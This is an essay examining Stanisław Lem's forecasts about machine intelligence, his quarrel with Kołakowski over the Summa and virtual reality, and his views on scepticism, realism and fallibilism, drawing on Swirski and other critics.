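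The comparison with evolution leaves out that an engineer has to choose a test of success. In nature, an animal that can't find food dies, so nobody has to choose one. In engineering, selection will produce whatever does well on the chosen test. The choice is fairly easy for a scientific theory, which should predict, but it is much less clear what the test for intelligence should be. If it is conversation, the process may produce a machine that is good at seeming intelligent, which is close to what Lem came to worry about in 1996.

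Brown thinks Lem foresaw deep learning, the method behind today's language models. In deep learning, a network of artificial neurons learns from examples by adjusting its connections. Lem did single out the perceptron, an early network of this kind that could learn to recognise letters and digits. He also expected useful machines to work "approximately" instead of by strict logic. The American psychologist Frank Rosenblatt invented the perceptron, so Lem deserves credit only for backing the idea. He was right that engineers would build machines whose inner workings they could not explain.

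Lem was less accurate about evolution. In deep learning, the training program usually calculates how each connection contributes to the error and adjusts them all in the direction that reduces it, rather than trying random changes and keeping the best. Natural selection works without this information, which is one reason it is so slow.

Lem also thought that a mind with a different history would be unlike ours. He called man "a rather ordinary intelligent being", produced by selection for a few traits. He made a similar argument decades later in one of his last emails to Swirski. According to Godhe's review, he thought contact with other civilisations was impossible because of the "almost limitless diversity" of evolutionary paths. Brown sees support for Lem in the uneven abilities of language models, which differ from those of people. This is only partly convincing, because the models learned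 from human writing, which is why GPT-4.5 could pass as a shy young person. Lem's argument applies better to a mind that develops without us.

Lem was also sure that nobody would bother to copy a human being, because nobody needed artificial people. He pointed out that physicists know how to turn mercury into gold, but nobody does it. Yet two chapters later, in a joke about Miss World, he described customers queuing up to meet artificial people and expected the chatty ones to be the most popular. The joke was a better guess about what the public would want from talking machines than his serious argument.

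### Swirski on machines that write

Swirski took up these questions in *From Literature to Biterature*, where he does not always reach Lem's conclusions. He disputes the account of computer authorship in Lem's *A History of Bitic Literature*, whose imaginary scholars call a text "bitic" if its real author is not human, even if people built the machine that wrote it.

According to Vidmar's summary, the book's forecast is Swirski's own. He predicts that people will hand over more and more of their lives to computers until they cannot survive without them. The computers will become independent and take no interest in people, and they will change themselves so quickly that we won't understand or even notice what they are doing. Swirski also expects societies to decide whether computers have rights on practical grounds, without waiting for a definition of consciousness. Lem, by contrast, thought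 in 1964 that a long enough conversation would answer the question.

One of Swirski's examples was an accident involving software with no aims of its own, so it does not support him. In August 2012 trading software at the American firm Knight Capital ran out of control and lost about $440 million. Vidmar lists this among the cases "for which we have no explanation". But the US Securities and Exchange Commission explained in October 2013 that a technician had failed to install new code on one of eight servers, and a disused function had started sending out orders.

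Lem's fiction has a precedent for indifferent machines. In *Golem XIV*, the American military builds a supercomputer and tries to instil loyalty to the national interest in it. Golem announces that it has no interest in military supremacy and does not give way when the generals threaten to dismantle it. It still talks to people out of curiosity, the one trait it shares with them, which Swirski's machines lack. In the story, Golem's lack of interest in power is supposed to mean that humanity is safe from it. The same lack of interest would not guarantee safety from Swirski's machines, because they would still need electricity, and people who cannot live without computers would be badly hurt if the computers stopped working for them.

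### Lem's warnings about machines

In the *Summa*, Lem dismissed the revolt of thinking machines as a myth that comes from imagining them as people, but in the same passage he warned of "surprises, problems, and dangers that we cannot even imagine today". The chapter also has a section on the dangers of "electrocracy", or government by machine. A warning about unimaginable dangers is hard to act on, but it follows from the rest of his argument, because people can't list in advance the ways a black box might go wrong if nobody understands how it works.

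In *The Future of AI*, Krzanowski and Polak (2021) read five tales from Lem's *The Cyberiad*, a set of comic fables about two robot inventors, as warnings about uncontrolled technology. In one, the inventor Trurl builds a machine that can make anything beginning with the letter n. When told to do nothing, it starts removing things from the universe to produce nothingness. In another, a huge calculating machine insists that two and two make seven, takes offence at being corrected and chases Trurl across the country. Krzanowski and Polak conclude that sufficiently complex systems will always be beyond our understanding. Zebrowski takes the second story to show that getting angry at being corrected is very human, and that engineers who set out to copy the human mind should expect to copy its faults.

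The first story fits the *Summa* better than the second. The machine that makes nothingness acts without malice, following Trurl's order in a sense he had not foreseen. The offended calculator is the kind of humanlike machine that Lem told readers in his essays to stop imagining. Lem claimed a milder motive than either reading suggests. When Swirski asked why he wrote, he said that after more than forty years he had become "increasingly given to simple curiosity" about what the world would look like.

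## Whether science can answer philosophical questions, and what cannot be known

Lem wanted philosophers to take the machines in the *Summa* seriously, but Leszek Kołakowski made fun of them. Kołakowski (1927–2009) was a historian of philosophy who began as a committed Marxist and was drifting away from the party by the 1960s. His review of the *Summa*, "Informacja i utopia" ("Information and Utopia"), came out in November 1964 in *Twórczość*, then Poland's leading literary monthly. The two men were still arguing about it in 1992.

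### Kołakowski's review

Kołakowski admired a good deal of the book, and admitted that he could not judge it properly. His first complaint, quoted at length in *Between an Animal and a Machine* (Majewski, 2018), was that Lem had mixed scientific facts with fantasies about the future, so that a reader might have trouble telling the fairy tales from the information. Kołakowski had nothing against science fiction, but he objected that Lem described his machines as if they were plans for a new bridge over the Vistula. He wrote that real technological dreams in Poland were of a telephone line from Warsaw to the suburb of Pruszków that did not cut out, and of razor blades that shaved.

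Kołakowski also called Lem a "brilliant ideologist of scientist technocracy", meaning someone who believes that technology can solve every real human problem. He saw that the book was full of dangers, so he was not accusing Lem of blind optimism. Kolwas (2010), in *Kołakowski i Lem*, explains the argument behind the label. Lem granted that metaphysical beliefs, which no observation can correct, comfort people, but he dismissed them as useless for explaining the world and harmful as a way of running a society. He then imagined a society governed by a machine with the best possible knowledge of it. The machine would pursue the aims its builders had set, and might fail to predict that people would mind if every sixth child grew a tail.

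Kołakowski replied that neither the machine's aims nor the people's objections come from observation. No measurement could show that it is bad for children to have tails. Both are values, and by Lem's own test they are as metaphysical as the beliefs he wanted to do without.

At the end of the review, Kołakowski took up the French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty's question of what modern science had left of philosophy. He answered, "everything that had been there before". He thought that scientists explain events, whereas philosophers try to understand them, which means organising experience according to what people value. For example, a doctor can explain why a patient died without helping the family make sense of the death. Kołakowski thought that Lem kept encountering philosophical questions while claiming that technology could do everything, and called him a philosopher in spite of himself.

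### Lem's replies

Lem first answered in a discussion of the book in the journal *Studia Filozoficzne*, which Leś dates to 1965. He said he was an ideologist of technocracy only in the sense that a man in a dinghy at sea is an ideologist of oars and sails. He had written that more technology was the only cure for technology's bad effects because he believed it, not out of enthusiasm. Leś agrees that the label was unfair, since Lem had said in the *Summa* that he did not want a machine to govern. But Lem's reply does not address the argument about values, since the man in the dinghy still has to decide where to go.

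Lem was much angrier in 1991 because Kołakowski had reprinted the review unchanged in a collection of his old essays. In "Thirty Years Later" he accused Kołakowski of never having looked at what engineers had achieved since 1964, and of relying on *infallibilitas philosophica*, the infallibility of philosophers. In Livingston's summary, Lem held that philosophers can ignore science and technology only "at the cost of absurdity". He thought virtual reality had proved this, because technology had now taken up a question that philosophers regarded as their own, how we know that the world we perceive is real.

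To show that people could confuse a simulation with reality, Lem cited W Industries, a company that forbade its employees to drive for half an hour after a simulated drive. Kolwas accepts this as sufficient, but it is weak evidence. *What Did Lem Think Over?* (Dzida, Jędrejek and Łukasik, 2022) describes how simulators make people ill when what they see conflicts with what they feel their bodies doing. An employee could therefore be too dizzy to drive while still knowing that the simulated drive was not real.

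Kołakowski replied in the same magazine that December. He wrote that he had never denied that illusions would improve and had dismissed only a perfect illusion as fantastic. He said that anyone who wanted an erotic session with the young Greta Garbo, without a nagging sense that something was wrong, would have to wait. He added that he himself had often mocked the idea of infallible philosophers, and that Lem seemed hurt that humanity did not admire him enough.

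Lem answered again in February 1992, but four years later he conceded the main point. "I sinned with triumphalism," he wrote. He compared existing virtual reality to the steam-driven three-wheeler that the French engineer Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot built in 1769, and phantomatics to a new Mercedes. The machine that Kołakowski had called fantastic did not exist, so it could not have proved him wrong.

### What is left of the review

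Livingston nevertheless thinks Lem was right to object. A philosopher's own tools, logic and the analysis of meanings, can show only whether a forecast is coherent. Whether anyone will build the machine depends on facts about nerves, computers and money, and philosophers have no special authority on those. In 1835, for example, the philosopher Auguste Comte declared that nobody would ever learn the chemical composition of the stars, but within thirty years astronomers were working it out from starlight. Kołakowski overreached in the same way if he thought that philosophy entitled him to a decisive verdict on Lem's forecasts.

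However, much of the review did not depend on philosophy. The joke about the telephones is an ordinary argument from experience, that a country which can't make razor blades won't soon make artificial worlds. This was reasonable in 1964, but Kołakowski underestimated how quickly technology can change, and so did Lem. Swirski points out that in *The Magellan Nebula* (1955) Lem dated the invention of crystals for storing information to the twenty-seventh century, but the first CDs were on sale less than thirty years after the novel. In *Twenty-Two Answers and Two Postscripts* (Csicsery-Ronay, 1986), an interview that predates the Reader, Lem said he had expected genetic engineering only in a future he would not live to see. Kołakowski's advice to worry about the telephones first would have left people even less prepared for these changes.

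His complaint about mixing facts with forecasts holds up better. Lem warned that he was writing about what could happen, but readers can't tell from that whether a particular machine is ten years away or a thousand. Swirski says a forecaster who wants credit should publish concrete predictions with dates. Lem gave no date for phantomatics, which is partly why the existence of virtual reality headsets could not settle the quarrel of 1991.

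Kołakowski also had the stronger argument about literature. In the chapter he later cut, Lem claimed that literature was in crisis because cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things, could describe human behaviour more precisely. Kołakowski answered that the crisis should then have begun with Hippocrates, who described people in medical terms in ancient Greece. Lem told Bereś that he regretted cutting the chapter.

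The argument about values also holds, and Livingston's point about forecasting does not affect it. Even if biologists one day explain why people have the values they do, as Lem could say they will, explaining why parents dislike tails would not show that the parents are right to dislike them.

"Everything that had been there before" is too strong, though. Aristotle taught that the heavens consist of a special element found nowhere on Earth. Astronomers disproved this with the same analysis of starlight that proved Comte wrong. Scientists can take over a philosophical question once they find observations that bear on it.

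Phantomatics is a poor example of this. Kolwas reports that the critic Małgorzata Szpakowska found a passage in which Kołakowski himself says that the mere possibility of a deceiving demon is enough to call all knowledge into question. Kolwas concludes that Kołakowski should have admitted that virtual reality affects the foundations of knowledge. The passage seems to support the opposite conclusion. If a mere possibility is enough, Descartes had already raised the doubt with his demon in 1641, and a machine could only make it more pressing. People don't worry about demons in daily life, but someone who spent yesterday in a phantomatic machine might well check whether he had left it. Engineers would then have given people a practical reason to ask the old question without answering it.

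### Science, philosophy and literature in the interviews

Swirski arrived in Kraków four months after Lem's last reply to Kołakowski. He was a more sympathetic questioner, and Yee reports that by 1994 he was asking Lem about science, its future, and its relationship with philosophy and the humanities. Lem found such questions "certainly more fruitful" than ones about his own fiction. Lem had long been interested in the border between science and philosophy. Dzida and colleagues quote him as saying in 1964 that he had looked for philosophy less among philosophers than among "cyberneticians, physicists, biologists".

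Lem also told Swirski that art is not a form of cognition. In the 1986 interview he had said that science and literature both "tell us something new about the world". He added that scientists give answers about how the world works and revise them as they learn more, while writers can ask questions that have no answers or that nobody fully understands. A novel may therefore give its reader a new thought without giving him knowledge that anyone could check. Although Lem's remark about art sounds like a change of mind, he could have held both views if by cognition he meant knowledge of that kind.

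Lem was less generous to philosophers in 1986. He called their pictures of the world "arbitrary", because nothing in them could show that they were right. Scientific models, by contrast, have to pass tests. He gave the example of the space shuttle *Discovery*, which could not have flown if the models behind it had been hopelessly wrong. He also thought it futile to build a complete philosophical system, since scientists would soon overturn the results it relied on. In his view, philosophers should limit themselves to the world as people know it and the human position in it.

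That is close to what Kołakowski had tried to defend in 1964. In the same interview Lem called himself an "unwitting philosopher", much as Kołakowski had, and suggested that he had picked up the habit from people who edited a philosophical journal, naming Kołakowski and one other. Majewski thinks the quarrel between Lem and Kołakowski rested on a misunderstanding, because Lem read a mixed review as a condemnation. Kolwas thinks their views of the world were too far apart for a real discussion. Majewski seems closer to the truth about what philosophers should do, but the two men did disagree about whether values could be left to engineers.

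### More than anyone can absorb

Lem had two reasons for thinking that science was outgrowing the people who do it. One was that its results had become impossible to picture. Physicists speak of the "colour" of quarks, the particles inside protons and neutrons, but this is a property in a mathematical theory and is nothing like the colour of a tomato or anything else in daily life. In 1986 Lem said that such results exceed human comprehension, but that scientists carry on without help from their senses.

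The other reason was the quantity of information. In the *Summa*, Lem compared science to a communication channel with limited capacity. A society can widen the channel by training more scientists, but if their number keeps doubling, it will eventually run out of people. Lem called this danger a "megabit bomb" and reused the phrase as the title of a 1999 collection. He proposed machine-grown knowledge as a solution.

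Specialists can cope for a while with the amount there is to read by dividing the work, since a chemist doesn't need to read about beetles. The problem is worse for anyone who, like Lem, wants to see how it all fits together. Leś describes Lem as a victim of the fragmentation of science, which he had tried to reverse on his own. Novelists have the same difficulty. Lem told Csicsery-Ronay that a writer who wants to judge the world must first understand it in all its variety, and that this was no longer possible in a conventional novel because a few characters could not represent a whole planet.

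Some limits on knowledge would remain even if people had more time to read. In *Errare Humanum Est*, a chapter of his 2015 book, Swirski attributes to Lem the view that people cannot avoid thinking about the world in human terms, and that these terms are inadequate to it. Lem went further in 1986, saying that science ends where no language, code or simulation is good enough for asking a question and answering it. He gave no example, and it is hard to see how he could have, because stating such a question would require a language for it.

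### Certainty, reality and error

Swirski's 2006 collection contains a chapter by Livingston called "Skepticism, Realism, Fallibilism", and Lem held some version of all three positions. His scepticism comes from phantomatics, because once phantomatic machines exist, nobody can be certain of being in the real world. Livingston reports that Lem takes a realist position in "Thirty Years Later", where he says that matter exists and that only one of the physicists' rival theories of it can be right. Fallibilism is the view that any of our beliefs may be wrong, and Lem expressed it in the 1986 interview when he said that a new scientific model is not final either.

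Realism, fallibilism and scepticism are compatible as long as the scepticism is mild, because realism is about what exists and the other two are about what people can know. A detective can be sure that only one of the suspects fired the gun but not know which one. In *Some Polish contributions to fallibilism*, Woleński gives the core of fallibilism as "No beliefs are absolutely secure", and treats scepticism as a separate view that a fallibilist may add. According to *Weird Fallibilism*, the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos held that a sceptic ranks all systems of belief equally, whereas a fallibilist thinks that scientists can get closer to the truth.

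Lem is a fallibilist. He does not think all beliefs are equally good, since he prefers physicists to fortune-tellers. Even in phantomatics, he denies only that the customer can be certain of being in the real world, and allows him to think it highly probable.

The source of this probability is less clear. According to Kolwas, Lem thought that people should judge by how good the available equipment is. But someone inside the machine can judge only by the equipment he sees there. A person who had lived since infancy in a programme set in 1950 would never have heard of phantomatics, and would conclude that his world was real. The method works only for people who are already right about where they are. This makes Lem's scepticism harder to keep mild than he suggests, though it doesn't make him inconsistent.

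In Lem's realist view, only one of two contradictory theories can be right, but physicists can't always tell at first whether two theories contradict each other. In the 1920s Werner Heisenberg and Erwin Schrödinger proposed versions of quantum mechanics that looked like rivals but turned out to be mathematically equivalent. Several interpretations of quantum mechanics make the same predictions but disagree about what is happening. If Lem is right, at most one of them can be true, but no experiment can distinguish between theories that predict the same result.

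A working machine does not prove that the theory behind it is true. Engineers can calculate a shuttle's orbit with Newton's laws, which physicists know to be slightly wrong. Lem made a similar point when he told Csicsery-Ronay that George Stephenson's locomotive would run today as well as it ever did, although scientists have abandoned the nineteenth-century picture of atoms. So a fallibilist should conclude from the flight of *Discovery* only that the models were accurate enough for the purpose.

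The claim that matter exists cannot pass even that test. The shuttle would appear to fly just as well to someone in a perfect phantomatic machine, so no observation could decide whether Lem's realism is true. By the standard he applied to philosophers in 1986, his realism is arbitrary. He could answer with a good argument, though a philosophical one, that science makes little sense unless there is a world for scientists to be wrong about.
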